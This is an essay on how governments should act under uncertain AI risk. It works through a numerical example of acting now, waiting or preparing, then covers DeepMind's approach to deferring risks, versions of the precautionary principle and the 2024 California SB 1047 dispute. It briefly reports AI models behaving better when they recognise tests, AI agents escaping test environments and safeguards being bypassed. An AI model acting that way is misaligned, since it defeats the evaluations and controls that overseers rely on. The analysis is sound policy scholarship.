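*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both ways of learning. It recommends an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how much a company may scale up a technology in each period, which the government adjusts as it learns. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy gives society a better guaranteed result when the government does not know how the company learns. They assume the company is keener on the technology than society is, so if it goes more slowly than the limit allows, it probably has a good reason, and the government only has to stop it from going too fast. But to set the limit, the government still needs its own estimate of the danger and a way to measure how far the company has scaled up.

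### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented, and only their proportions matter. An AI risk is real with probability p. If it is real and nobody has reduced it, the harm is 100. A protective measure costs 4 and cuts the harm to 20. Evidence about the risk is always correct, but it arrives in time only with probability q. Nobody knows when the harm would occur, so the government cannot simply hold off until the last moment. It has three options:

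- **Act now.** The government pays 4 in any case and suffers harm of 20 if the risk is real. The expected loss is 4 + 20p.
- **Wait.** If the risk is not real, the government loses nothing. If it is real, timely evidence lets the government act for a total loss of 24, but without that evidence it loses 100. The expected loss is p(24q + 100(1 − q)), and q is 0.3.
- **Prepare.** The government spends 1 on better tests, trained staff and a measure drafted in advance. This raises q to 0.8, and the expected loss is 1 + p(24q + 100(1 − q)).

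| Probability that the risk is real | Act now | Wait | Prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.20 | 0.77 | 1.39 |
| 10% | 6.00 | 7.72 | 4.92 |
| 30% | 10.00 | 23.16 | 12.76 |

Preparing has the lowest expected loss when p is between about 2.6% and 15.6%. Waiting is best below that range, and acting now is best above it.

At 10%, a government that expected no further evidence would act, because acting costs 6 and never acting costs 10. Preparing costs 1.08 less than acting now because the government will probably learn in time whether it needs the measure. Waiting without preparing is the worst of the three options, even though it also keeps the choice open, because the evidence on a real risk comes too late seven times in ten. Waiting would match acting now only if q were about 0.53.

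Preparing is the better choice only if it raises q enough. If the same spending raised q only to 0.6, preparing would cost 6.44 on average, and the government would do better to act at once. A new office that produces reports but cannot speed up either the tests or the response may not raise q enough.

The range also shifts when other assumptions change:

| Change to the example | Preparing is best when p is between |
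|---|---|
| No change | 2.6% and 15.6% |
| The measure costs 10 instead of 4 | 2.9% and 37.5% |
| The government recovers half the cost of acting now if the risk proves unreal | 2.6% and 5.8% |
| The measure cuts the harm only to 60 | 5.6% and 26.8% |
| The harm is ten times as large, with or without the measure | 0.25% and 1.8% |

The second and third rows of figures show Pindyck's point about policy costs. An expensive measure should wait for stronger evidence, while a measure that the government can cheaply withdraw is worth adopting much earlier. In the table's last row, even a 2% probability justifies acting now.

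### If the evidence misleads or nobody knows the odds

Evidence can miss a real risk or raise a false alarm. In this example, a miss means the government loses 100 instead of 24, while a false alarm wastes 4. At p = 10%, preparing stops being the best choice if the evidence misses more than about 18% of real risks. If the only errors are false alarms, they would have to occur in 30% of harmless cases before acting now was equally good. The possibility that models behave better when they recognise a test is therefore more troubling here than a test that is too sensitive. This conclusion depends on false alarms causing only a small loss. If one led to a law that blocked useful products for ten years, the loss would be far above 4.

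A government's advisers may disagree about the probability p. Suppose half put it at 2% and half at 18%. Each expected loss rises linearly with p, so a government that trusts both groups equally can use the average, 10%, and prepare. The disagreement does not change the decision, but it is a good reason to look for evidence that would resolve it.

An average means less when the advisers have no sound basis for their numbers. The government can then ask how far each option could fall short of the best one. If p could be anywhere from 1% to 30%, preparing falls short by at most 2.76, acting now by at most 3.43, and waiting by as much as 13.16. Preparing looks safest over that range, but if p could be above about 33%, acting now has the smaller worst shortfall. The worst-case rules linked to the precautionary principle raise the same difficulty, because someone has to decide which possibilities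 to take seriously.

### Google DeepMind's rule for deferring risks

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Google DeepMind respond to the dilemma in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, published in April 2025. They recommend that developers handle most risks by "observe and mitigate", which means releasing a technology in stages, watching for harm and tightening the safeguards where it appears. They argue that premature rules often backfire, and they cite airline deregulation, which brought economic benefits without making flying less safe. The example supports their argument less than it seems to, because deregulation in the United States removed controls on fares and routes but left the safety rules in place.

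Shah and colleagues define severe harms as incidents that significantly harm humanity, and leave it to society to decide exactly where severe harm begins. Observation is not enough for such harms. Scientists on the Manhattan Project, for example, had to use theoretical analysis to rule out that a nuclear weapon would ignite the atmosphere.

Among severe risks, they work now on those from capabilities they can foresee and defer those that would require capabilities not yet on the horizon. By the time such a capability approaches, researchers will have better evidence and safeguards will be easier to design. The current work covers misuse by people and misalignment, in which an AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. The deferred risks include those from superintelligence and from AI systems that edit their own weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves.

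In the worked example's terms, Google DeepMind defers a risk when it expects q to be high without special effort. That expectation depends on what Shah and colleagues call approximate continuity, the assumption that general capabilities do not make large jumps when inputs such as computing power, data and research effort grow smoothly. They can accept surprises that are fairly small, rare and limited to a narrow skill.

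The evidence on broad capabilities mostly supports them. In one study they cite, researchers predicted scores on broad benchmarks to within 20 percentage points for models trained with ten times as much computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many tests on a common scale and finds that the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. It notes that the trend may have changed with the arrival of reasoning models. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) calls the trend "steady rather than sudden" and concludes that institutions can plan for it. It also warns that if progress continues, an institution that waits for it to level off will have to make larger changes in less time.

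An average can conceal jumps in single skills, however. An error of 20 points could separate a model that fails half the time from one that usually succeeds. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a model may acquire many separate skills abruptly while its overall error falls smoothly, because the skills appear at different points in training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how models improved sharply at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. That gain came from how people used the models and required no growth in the inputs that Shah and colleagues track. Shah and colleagues reply that causing severe harm takes a complex plan, so one sudden skill is of little use while the others lag behind. This is reasonable for most threats, but less reassuring when an attacker lacks only one skill.

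Hacking partly tests the rule. In April 2025, Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote that models might soon be capable of cyberattacks, because one had already found at least one previously unknown flaw in real software. Mythos Preview proved them right a year later. But Epoch AI measured a jump seven months ahead of the trend, which is a serious loss of time for a defender who needs a year to prepare.

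The larger problem is that continuous progress does not guarantee lead time. Shah and colleagues assume that progress is smooth relative to inputs, not calendar time. If AI systems take over much of AI research, the inputs themselves could grow so fast that years of progress fit into months. The company proposes using AI to speed up safety research as well, though Shah and colleagues admit that nobody can predict which kind of research would gain more. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that outsiders may not see rapid gains inside a laboratory until the company decides to release the model. A government may therefore be surprised by a capability that its developer saw emerge gradually. A government that adopts the rule needs to have access to developers' results and to decide in advance which result will end the deferral.

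### Deepfake fraud, biological misuse and loss of control

Deepfake fraud is well established, so p is close to 1. At p = 1 in the worked example, acting costs 24, preparing 40.2 and waiting 77.2. It is still uncertain which measures work, and Gans's argument applies well here because people find out mainly by trying them. A bank can require a call back to a known number before it makes a large transfer, compare its losses with those of other banks, and drop the rule if it does not help. Each fraud is also small enough for "observe and mitigate". Option value still counts against measures that are hard to undo, such as a general ban on voice cloning, which would also affect people who have lost their own voices to illness.

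Biological misuse calls for more preparation. The harm could be enormous and permanent, so the relevant row of the table is the one where acting now is best above 1.8%. Researchers can study this risk in laboratories, as Acemoglu and Lensman's model assumes, so nobody has to learn about it through public use. But such trials lag behind new models, so a government that only waits has a low q. It can raise q by funding the next trial before the next model arrives. Meanwhile, there is a good case for reversible measures, such as limiting the most dangerous kinds of biological assistance to vetted users. The case for delaying a release is strongest for the weights of a model that might cross the line, since nobody can take them back. The delay would hold back researchers who would have used the model for legitimate work.

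Loss of control is the hardest of these cases because every number in the example is in dispute. Estimates of p differ widely, a model might behave well only when it recognises that it is being tested, and an irreversible loss of control would leave no chance to learn from the mistake. The benefit of acting is just as uncertain. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a regulator that wants to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe without delaying any stage of AI development by more than a year. Extra time helps only if safety researchers use it to reduce the risk. In Gan's scenario, a laboratory that devotes all its computing power to safety research halves the danger every 2.9 months, and it needs almost six halvings to meet the cap. If the research is less than 57% as productive as he assumes, no policy can meet both the risk cap and the limit on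 delay.

Gan's numbers rest on judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, including a 75% chance of catastrophe if development continues at full speed. Someone who thinks the chance is 1% will reject the scenario, but the question about productivity remains. In the worked example, a weaker measure that cuts the harm to 60 is worth adopting immediately only if p is above about 27%. A government that doubts both the danger and the remedy therefore has good reason to fund safety research now and measure its results before committing to a long pause. According to Gan, nobody has yet measured how much a month of such research reduces the risk.

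## How the dilemma compares with the precautionary principle

A government that cannot credibly quantify a risk may look for a rule that does not require it to. The best-known is the precautionary principle, a family of rules under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay protection against serious harm. It grew out of German environmental policy in the 1970s, and versions of it now appear in many international agreements. The principle and the evidence dilemma share the concern that harm may occur before there is proof of the risk. What a government should do about this depends on the version of the principle, and some versions go much further than the dilemma.

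### Rio, Wingspread and Brussels

The most quoted version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. If environmental damage could be serious or irreversible, governments may not treat gaps in the science as "a reason for postponing cost-effective measures" to prevent it. The principle therefore does not cover damage that would be minor and reversible, or measures that are not cost-effective.

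The *Wingspread Statement* of 1998 set out a stronger version. About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists from the United States, Canada and Europe wrote it at a conference at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*. It calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity raises threats of harm to health or the environment, even if science has not fully established some of the causes and effects. It includes neither of the Rio limits. It also places the burden of proof on an activity's proponents, meaning the people who want to carry it out, and not on the public.

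The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) is more practical. The Commission wrote it partly to stop governments from using precaution as an excuse to protect their own industries. It describes a dilemma over whether to act when scientists suspect a cause of harm but have not demonstrated it, similar to the one the AI experts described 25 years later. Before invoking the principle, officials have to identify a possible harm and obtain a scientific evaluation that is as complete as possible. They then make a political judgement about how much risk society will accept. The right response may be to do nothing, fund research or inform the public.

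The Commission wants any measures officials take to be proportionate to their chosen level of protection, to treat like cases alike and to fit with earlier measures in similar fields. Officials must also examine the benefits and costs of both action and inaction, and review each measure as the science develops. They should be able to make somebody responsible for producing the missing evidence.

The measures are therefore provisional, but the Commission ties their duration to scientific knowledge, not a date. A measure stays in force while the data are incomplete and society considers the risk too high. This works for a pesticide if regulators know which studies would resolve the uncertainty. It is less suitable for general-purpose AI, because every new model brings new uncertainty, so a provisional rule might never end. An expiry date would force the legislature to review the rule, but it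 could remove a protection while the evidence was still missing.

### What each version commits a government to

The texts combine three claims that a government can accept or reject separately:

- **Uncertainty does not excuse inaction.** This is the claim in Principle 15. A government may still decline to act, but it needs a better reason than missing proof, such as the cost of the measure.
- **Uncertainty justifies action.** Under the Wingspread wording, a threat of harm is enough to call for a measure.
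- **The proponent must prove safety.** The Wingspread participants wanted this as a general rule. The European Union applies it to medicines, pesticides and food additives. For other products, officials may consider it only case by case, as EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, an official summary of the communication, explains.

The evidence dilemma is compatible with the claim that uncertainty does not excuse inaction, since a minister who waits for proof ignores the harm that may come first. But it does not commit anyone to the other two claims, because the experts also see drawbacks in acting early. A reader who takes both the harm of waiting and the drawbacks of acting early seriously can still conclude that a particular AI law is premature, or that developers should have to show that a model is safe before releasing it. The United Nations panel, which described only the danger of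 deciding too late, came closer to the claim that uncertainty justifies action.

The precautionary texts and the dilemma also deal with different kinds of uncertainty. Principle 15 is about uncertainty over the threat, and it assumes that officials can tell which measures are cost-effective. That assumption is often reasonable for pollution. Engineers can measure how much of a chemical a filter removes from a factory's waste water, even if doctors disagree about what the chemical does to people. With AI, the remedy may be as uncertain as the threat. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, found a way around the safeguards against misuse in every system it tried. A government that wants to require such safeguards can therefore accept Principle 15 in full and still not know whether the principle covers that requirement.

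### Sunstein's objection

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made the best-known case against the strong versions of the principle. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) accepts the Rio wording as a truism, but a useful one, because nearly a fifth of Americans had agreed in a poll that the country should take no costly steps against global warming until everyone was sure it was a problem. He also finds the Commission's approach generally sensible. For such moderate versions, he thinks the main task is to match the response to the evidence. Weak evidence might justify research, stronger evidence might justify telling the public, and still stronger evidence might justify controls.

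Cass Sunstein criticizes a strong version of the precautionary principle, which requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost high. He argues that this rule gives no guidance, because regulation creates risks too. If a possible risk is enough to forbid something, the rule forbids regulation, inaction and everything in between. Strict testing of new medicines, for example, protects patients from dangerous drugs but also keeps useful drugs from patients who need them. A ban on nuclear power removes the risk of a reactor accident, but the country may then burn more coal.

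Claude Mythos Preview, the model with unusual hacking skills, shows how the objection applies to AI. A general release in April 2026 would have helped attackers. Withholding the model from everyone would have denied defenders a tool for finding flaws before somebody else did. Anthropic gave it to selected organisations, which left the rest without it. Each choice carried a possible risk to safety, so Sunstein's strong rule would have forbidden them all.

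Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle appears to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They dislike losses more than they like equal gains, pay attention to dangers that come easily to mind, and may ignore how unlikely a disaster is. A pandemic made with the help of AI is much easier to picture than the patients who would have lived if AI had sped up the search for a medicine. The same habits can also work against caution. Once hundreds of millions of people use a chatbot, they will feel it as a loss if a regulator removes one of its functions.

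### Replies to the objection

One reply, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from the economist Alan Randall, is that Sunstein attacks a rule few people hold. Most versions of the precautionary principle apply only to severe dangers, and the risks of acting and of not acting are seldom equal. With asbestos, for example, regulating too late did far more harm than regulating too early would have. The reply works for asbestos because the damage is now known. In AI policy, people still disagree about whether acting or not acting is riskier, so the reply assumes an answer to the question in dispute.

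The philosopher Daniel Steel takes the objection more seriously, and in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* he rejects several of the usual replies. Some defenders set a minimum standard of evidence that a threat has to meet. Steel points out that the contradiction returns whenever the side effects of the precaution meet the same standard. Others argue that a duty to avoid doing harm outweighs a duty to do good. But a regulation is a government action, so the duty to avoid doing harm also applies to any harm the regulation causes.

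Steel's own solution is to define proportionality more exactly. A rule of precaution has three adjustable parts: how much evidence it requires, how bad the harm has to be and what the government should then do. Two tests apply to the result:

- **Consistency.** The rule that recommends a precaution must not also recommend against it.
- **Efficiency.** Among the precautions that pass the consistency test, the government should prefer the less costly.

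Suppose a government adopts the rule "if there is some scientific evidence that an AI model could contribute to mass deaths, ban it". Suppose there is also some scientific evidence that a ban would contribute to mass deaths, because researchers use the same model to develop vaccines. The rule then counts against the ban it recommends, so it fails the consistency test. The government can adjust the rule by choosing a lighter measure, such as limiting the model's detailed help with dangerous viruses to vetted researchers. The adjusted rule passes if there is no comparable evidence that this measure would contribute to mass deaths. The government could also require stronger evidence, so that only the better-supported of the two dangers triggers the rule.

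The consistency test removes the contradiction that Sunstein found, but officials can pass it too easily, because they will find no evidence of the harm their measure might do if they never look for it. Opponents of a measure can abuse the comparison of costs to delay it, by demanding one more study each time. Steel guards against this with a more basic requirement that officials avoid any decision rule that lets scientific uncertainty paralyse them.

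The legal scholar Noah Sachs defends the strong principle in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (2011). He argues that putting the burden of proof on companies makes clear to them that they must research the risks of what they sell. This argument has some force for AI, because developers hold much of the evidence that governments lack. It does not answer Sunstein's point about medicines, since patients still wait while a company gathers its proof.

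### Gardiner's conditions and AI

Several philosophers have tried to turn the precautionary principle into an exact decision rule, usually maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. As a general rule, maximin is far too cautious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a choice between one option with possible outcomes worth 7 or 6 and another with possible outcomes worth 15 or 5. Maximin favours the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1.

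The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed in 2006 that policymakers use maximin only when four conditions hold, which he drew from the work of John Rawls. AI meets some of these conditions better than others.

*Nobody has reliable probabilities.* This condition holds for an irreversible loss of control over AI, but not for deepfake fraud, which happens every day. Biological misuse lies in between. Laboratory trials have begun to show how much AI helps beginners, but nobody can convert the results into the probability of an attack. Steel's stricter version of the condition requires that nothing at all be known about the probabilities, and almost no AI risk would meet it.

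*Decision-makers care little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.* A general halt to AI development does not meet this condition for anyone who expects AI to bring large benefits in medicine or science. A narrow restriction can meet it, such as one on step-by-step help with recovering a live virus, because very few people need that help and vetted researchers could still have it. Some philosophers instead take the condition to mean that certain outcomes are so bad that no gain could make up for them. A person who thinks this about human extinction may accept a precaution even if it means giving up very large benefits, and further data on AI will not settle whether that person is right.

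*The other options could lead to an unacceptable outcome, while the cautious one could not.* A severe pandemic is clearly unacceptable, but an AI precaution may not rule one out. A national law does not bind developers abroad or recall a model that people have already downloaded, and users may find ways around a safeguard. An AI precaution usually makes the worst outcome less likely or less severe, which is valuable but does not meet Gardiner's condition.

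*The feared outcome is realistic.* Several authors require this, the philosopher Jeroen Hopster notes, and one calls it an "anti-paranoia requirement". Biological misuse meets this condition, because models already give accurate help with parts of the work. Whether loss of control meets it is more controversial. AI agents have escaped from test environments, which makes some steps towards loss of control realistic, but those incidents do not show that people would be unable to regain control.

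Restrictions on the most dangerous biological help therefore come closest to meeting all four conditions, while a general halt to AI development is far from meeting them. Steel would find this unhelpful because he thinks Gardiner's conditions describe easy decisions, in which a measure with few drawbacks reliably prevents a catastrophe and almost any sensible rule would recommend it. They don't help when the measure has serious drawbacks or might fail, which is true of most of the disputed AI measures. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) goes further and argues that Gardiner's rule doesn't match people's intuitions even in the central cases. It compares the rule with the varied precautions people take in navigation, which nobody can rank from weak to strong.

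### Worst-case rules in the worked example

A second rule, minimax regret, gives some weight to missed benefits. An option's regret is the difference between its result and the best result any option would have produced in the same circumstances. Under this rule, policymakers choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

Maximin and minimax regret can conflict, as the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson showed with the case of a dying lake. Adding iron acetate might save the lake, might be unnecessary or might fail, and in any case it harms animals that drink the water. If the death of the lake counts as a loss of 12 and the harm to the animals as a loss of 5, the worst result of treatment is a loss of 17. The worst result of doing nothing is a loss of 12, so maximin favours doing nothing. The regret from doing nothing is 7 if treatment would have worked, while the regret from treatment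 is never above 5, so minimax regret favours treatment.

However, the rules give the same answer in the previous section's example of an uncertain AI risk. The table shows the loss from each option. The government adopts the same protective measure in all three options, but at different times.

| What turns out to be true | Act now | Wait | Prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risk is not real | 4 | 0 | 1 |
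| The risk is real and the evidence arrives in time | 24 | 24 | 25 |
| The risk is real and the evidence arrives too late | 24 | 100 | 101 |
| **Worst loss** | 24 | 100 | 101 |
| **Largest regret** | 4 | 76 | 77 |

Both rules favour acting now. They rank preparing last because a government that prepares and still learns too late loses 100 to the harm and 1 to the preparation. If the risk is real, preparing cuts the chance of late evidence from 70% to 20%, but neither rule takes account of probabilities, so this benefit doesn't affect the ranking. That is a serious defect when the most promising measures, such as better tests and trained staff, work by changing the odds.

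The result also depends on the loss from acting early never exceeding 24. Suppose instead that an early measure could be disastrous if the risk is not real, perhaps because it blocks a valuable technology for decades. Once that loss could exceed 100, maximin favours waiting, even though the danger from AI has not changed. Minimax regret favours waiting once the loss could exceed 76. If the possible loss is 90, for example, maximin favours acting now and minimax regret favours waiting.

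A worst-case rule such as maximin thus gives a clear answer only after people have agreed how badly a regulation could turn out. The experts' February 2026 wording, that early measures may do harm, leaves this open. Opponents of a law can describe a world where it has prevented cures for major diseases, while supporters can describe a catastrophe that happens without it. Maximin then selects the policy whose worst outcome, as described, is less bad.

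A government can be cautious without going that far. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for paying special attention to the worst case. The first is that people who lack precise probabilities should decide as if the probabilities were unfavourable. The second is that bad outcomes deserve extra weight even when the probabilities are known. Someone who accepts only the second reason can still prefer the option that makes bad outcomes less likely, and so can properly value preparation.

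### Options that do tolerably well in many futures

Analysts who use robust decision-making also avoid relying on a single estimate, but they consider more than the worst case. They test each option in many possible futures, which may differ in how large the danger is, how soon evidence arrives and how well the measure works. They look for an option that does tolerably well in most of these futures, even if it is best in only a few. Then they study the futures in which it does badly and try to improve it. Steel mentions a related approach, robust adaptive planning, among the ideas that other authors have connected with the precautionary principle.

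The worked example allows a small test of this kind. The previous section showed how far each option's expected loss could exceed the best option's if the probability of a real risk were anywhere from 1% to 30%. The table adds two other sets of assumptions.

| Assumptions | Act now | Wait | Prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 3.43 | 13.16 | 2.76 |
| Preparation works poorly: timely evidence has a 60% chance, not 80% | 3.43 | 13.16 | 7.32 |
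| The measure is weak: it cuts the harm to 60, not 20 | 3.71 | 4.76 | 0.82 |

If the government can tolerate a shortfall of 3, preparing is acceptable in most of these futures. Its shortfall is larger than 3 only if preparing works poorly and the probability that the risk is real is above about 17%. Acting now exceeds the limit when the risk is very unlikely to be real, and waiting exceeds it when the risk is likely to be real.

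This failure suggests a better plan, in which the government prepares now and checks after a year whether test results are arriving sooner. If they are not, and the risk might still be fairly likely, it adopts the measure without waiting for more evidence. Measures that help against many threats at once, such as resilience to cyberattacks whatever their source, also tend to do well when plans are tested this way.

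The method still depends on judgement. If the government could tolerate a shortfall of 4, acting now would be acceptable everywhere in the table, but preparing would not. The analysts also left out futures in which an early measure does lasting damage, and including them would make acting now look worse. But critics can see these choices and rerun the test with their own. With maximin, by contrast, one extreme scenario can settle the decision regardless of what else people know about the risk.

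### Can estimates of extinction risk guide policy?

Even a range from 1% to 30% needs some basis. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor deny that anyone can supply a usable figure for the most extreme AI risk, human extinction. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) examines how a forecaster could justify such a probability to a sceptic.

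Estimates of the risk of extinction from AI rest on personal judgement. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from the records of similar drivers, but no past events are similar enough to extinction caused by AI. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining records of small impacts with physics, but there is no comparable theory of how AI and its governance will develop. People's judgements differ widely. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and a quarter of the experts put it at 12% or more. The median among "superforecasters", people with special training or a strong record in forecasting, was 0.38%.

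Forecasters' records on other questions do not show whose estimates of very small risks to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a figure below 1%. Under a common scoring method, it would take roughly a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other is better. Someone could therefore exaggerate very small risks for a whole career, and no one could detect it.

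Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a state cannot legitimately limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that do more good than harm even if the risk of extinction is negligible.

Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism of the risk estimates is convincing, but it gives less support to their conclusion about policy. A reader commented under the essay that uncertainty applies in both directions. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restrictions on AI development are likely to increase the risk of extinction, which is also a judgement about an unprecedented event, and they leave the argument for it to a later essay. They discuss only why forecasters might exaggerate the risk, because they think that people who want to restrict freedom bear the burden of proof. The Wingspread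 participants placed that burden on the people who create the risk. Evidence about AI cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about who should bear the consequences of uncertainty.

A government also cannot avoid taking some view of the probability. In the worked example, waiting makes sense only if the probability is below about 2.6%, so a government that waits is assuming it is lower than that, even if it never writes down a number. The spread of estimates matters, because in the example waiting would be the best choice at the superforecasters' median of 0.38%, and preparing would be best at the experts' median of 3%. If the harm were ten times as large, preparing would be best at 0.38% and acting now would be best at 3%. But the government only has to judge on which side of a threshold the probability lies, and some mistakes lead to only small losses. In the original example, a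 government that prepares when the true probability is 0.38% loses less than 1 compared with waiting.

The essay's argument does not apply to every AI risk. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI's scores on particular tests or its effects on the economy, because forecasters can build a track record on such questions. Evidence is also accumulating on hacking and on help for novices in biology, but not on extinction.

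The absence of reliable probabilities is the first of Gardiner's conditions for reasoning from the worst case, so it is not a reason to do less about extinction itself. Narayanan and Kapoor would do better to rely on his other conditions and argue that restrictions on AI development would have large downsides and might not prevent the catastrophe. Supporters of such restrictions would then have to show how a particular measure would work, which they can do without agreeing on a probability of extinction.

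## How much proof to demand, and how to get more evidence

Wherever the burden of proof lies, a government has to decide how much evidence a measure needs. Californians argued over this in 2024, when the state legislature passed a bill on frontier models and the governor vetoed it. Both sides later found some common ground in laws that require companies to produce evidence. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted such laws (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026), and the European Union has similar rules.

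### The dispute of 2024

California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) would have required developers of the largest AI models, and the companies that supply their computing power, to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. It would also have created a state board to oversee them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) wrote that a Californian approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science".

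Newsom did not go as far as demanding to see harm before regulating, though critics have read him that way. He wrote that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe, and he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. His main objection was that the bill selected models by their size and cost, so it would have applied strict standards to a large model doing harmless work and missed a small, specialised model that might be more dangerous. He feared that this would give the public a false sense of security. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, rejected any suggestion that it lacked an empirical basis, and warned that the veto left AI companies without binding restrictions.

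Five days before the veto, 17 researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a short call for a different approach (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal" policy, the evidence of the risk should meet a high standard, but they did not define either term. They also wanted more transparency, a system for detecting dangerous capabilities early, and a blueprint matching possible future conditions to policy responses. They therefore did want governments to act, but they left open who would have to disclose what, and to whom.

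Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, demanded more proof. In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024), he argued that governments should keep to their existing rules for computer systems until they understand the marginal risk of AI. He defined marginal risk as a new class of risk that requires a fundamental change in policy. Bommasani and the other 16 researchers used the term in its usual, broader sense. If AI doubled the number of successful cyberattacks, they would count the extra attacks as marginal risk, while Casado could reply that hacking is an old risk that existing law covers.

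Casado pointed to two false alarms. Many people had called OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, and many had expected deepfakes to skew the 2024 American presidential election. These are fair reasons to distrust similar forecasts, but they are weak evidence about the next model. The alarm over Claude Mythos Preview, sixteen months later, was at least partly justified. Casado also didn't explain who would measure the marginal risk. Laboratory trials are slow and expensive, and the developers hold much of the other evidence.

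### Why demanding evidence can prevent it

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that too high a standard of proof can block the rules that would produce the proof. Companies have little reason to write down dangers that could embarrass them. The paper quotes a legal guide warning companies that an engineer's email about a design flaw may later help the other side in court. If nobody requires companies to document risks, much of the evidence will never exist, and a government that waits for it may wait indefinitely.

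Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their AI systems, while process regulation governs how they do it, for example by requiring them to document, test or report. In food regulation, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule and requiring nutrition labels is a process rule. Limited scientific understanding can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but Casper and colleagues see it as a reason to adopt a process rule sooner.

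They list 15 measures of the second kind, including registering frontier models with the government, assessing risks, documenting shutdown procedures and reporting incidents. By their count, the European Union had nine of these in full and five in part as of February 2025. The United States had one, a government AI institute, and had proposed parts of two others.

Casper and colleagues consider two objections, the first being that the 15 measures would burden developers. They reply that major companies have already promised to do the most demanding ones, such as risk assessments. But if a rule adds little burden because companies already follow it, it also adds less evidence. Its main value is then to bind companies that have made no such promises and stop the others from quietly dropping theirs.

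The second objection is that reporting rules lead to heavier regulation and to lawsuits. Casper and colleagues accept that this can happen, but argue that lawmakers would regulate further only because the new information had persuaded them. In their view, a democratic society should not need protection from information about the products it uses. This answer is sound but incomplete, because Casper and colleagues also want courts to compare one developer's documents with another's, so that companies take more care. Such a process rule would put pressure on how companies act, and lawmakers should consider that effect when they weigh the rule's advantages and drawbacks.

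### Tobacco, oil and AI

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* points out that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies spent decades calling for more research while they delayed regulation. Casper and colleagues print three unlabelled quotations and ask readers to guess which come from those debates and which from the debate on AI. The quotations are from a cancer doctor testifying to Congress about tobacco in 1965, a climate sceptic writing in 1990, and a group of members of Congress who opposed SB 1047.

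The similarity between the quotations doesn't show whether the danger is real, because someone who sincerely doubted a danger would ask for evidence in much the same words as someone who was hiding it. The examples are also cases where delay proved disastrous. A fair test would include alarms that came to nothing, such as the one over GPT-2.

The tobacco case differs from AI in other ways. By 1965, doctors could count the smokers who had died of lung cancer, but no AI catastrophe has happened, so there are no victims to count. Tobacco companies denied that their product was dangerous, while several AI companies publish alarming test results about their own. The 17 researchers asked for more disclosure, which the tobacco industry resisted. Casado was also open about his interest. According to Fortune (2024), he said that as a venture capitalist he clearly had a bias and should not be driving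 the conversation, though he had been over SB 1047. Casper and colleagues have a stronger complaint about the 17 researchers, five of whom had ties to AI companies that their article did not list. The article later acknowledged that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but did not name them.

The oil industry offers a closer parallel, because it concerns what companies knew. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recounts that an engineer warned a secret task force of the American Petroleum Institute that climate change could halt economic growth. Six months later, the institute published a booklet that played down the danger. Bommasani and colleagues say they do not attribute the same motives to AI companies. They conclude that outsiders need a way to check what an industry knows, whether or not the industry is honest. This holds for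 AI even if the comparison with tobacco is unfair.

By July 2025 the two camps had moved closer together. All 17 researchers and three new co-authors published a paper in Science. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, said the paper aimed to show how policymakers can "grow the evidence base now". The 20 researchers acknowledged that tobacco and oil companies had misused uncertainty, and this time they listed their ties to industry. Much as Casper and colleagues had proposed, they wanted governments to encourage testing before release, monitor harm afterwards, protect independent researchers and require major AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices.

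Casper and colleagues still disagreed with the 20 scholars on some points. Casper's group would let governments require independent risk assessments, while the scholars preferred to give companies incentives for testing. The paper in Science mostly left for future work the question of how strong the evidence must be before a government restricts a model.

### A standard of proof that rises with the stakes

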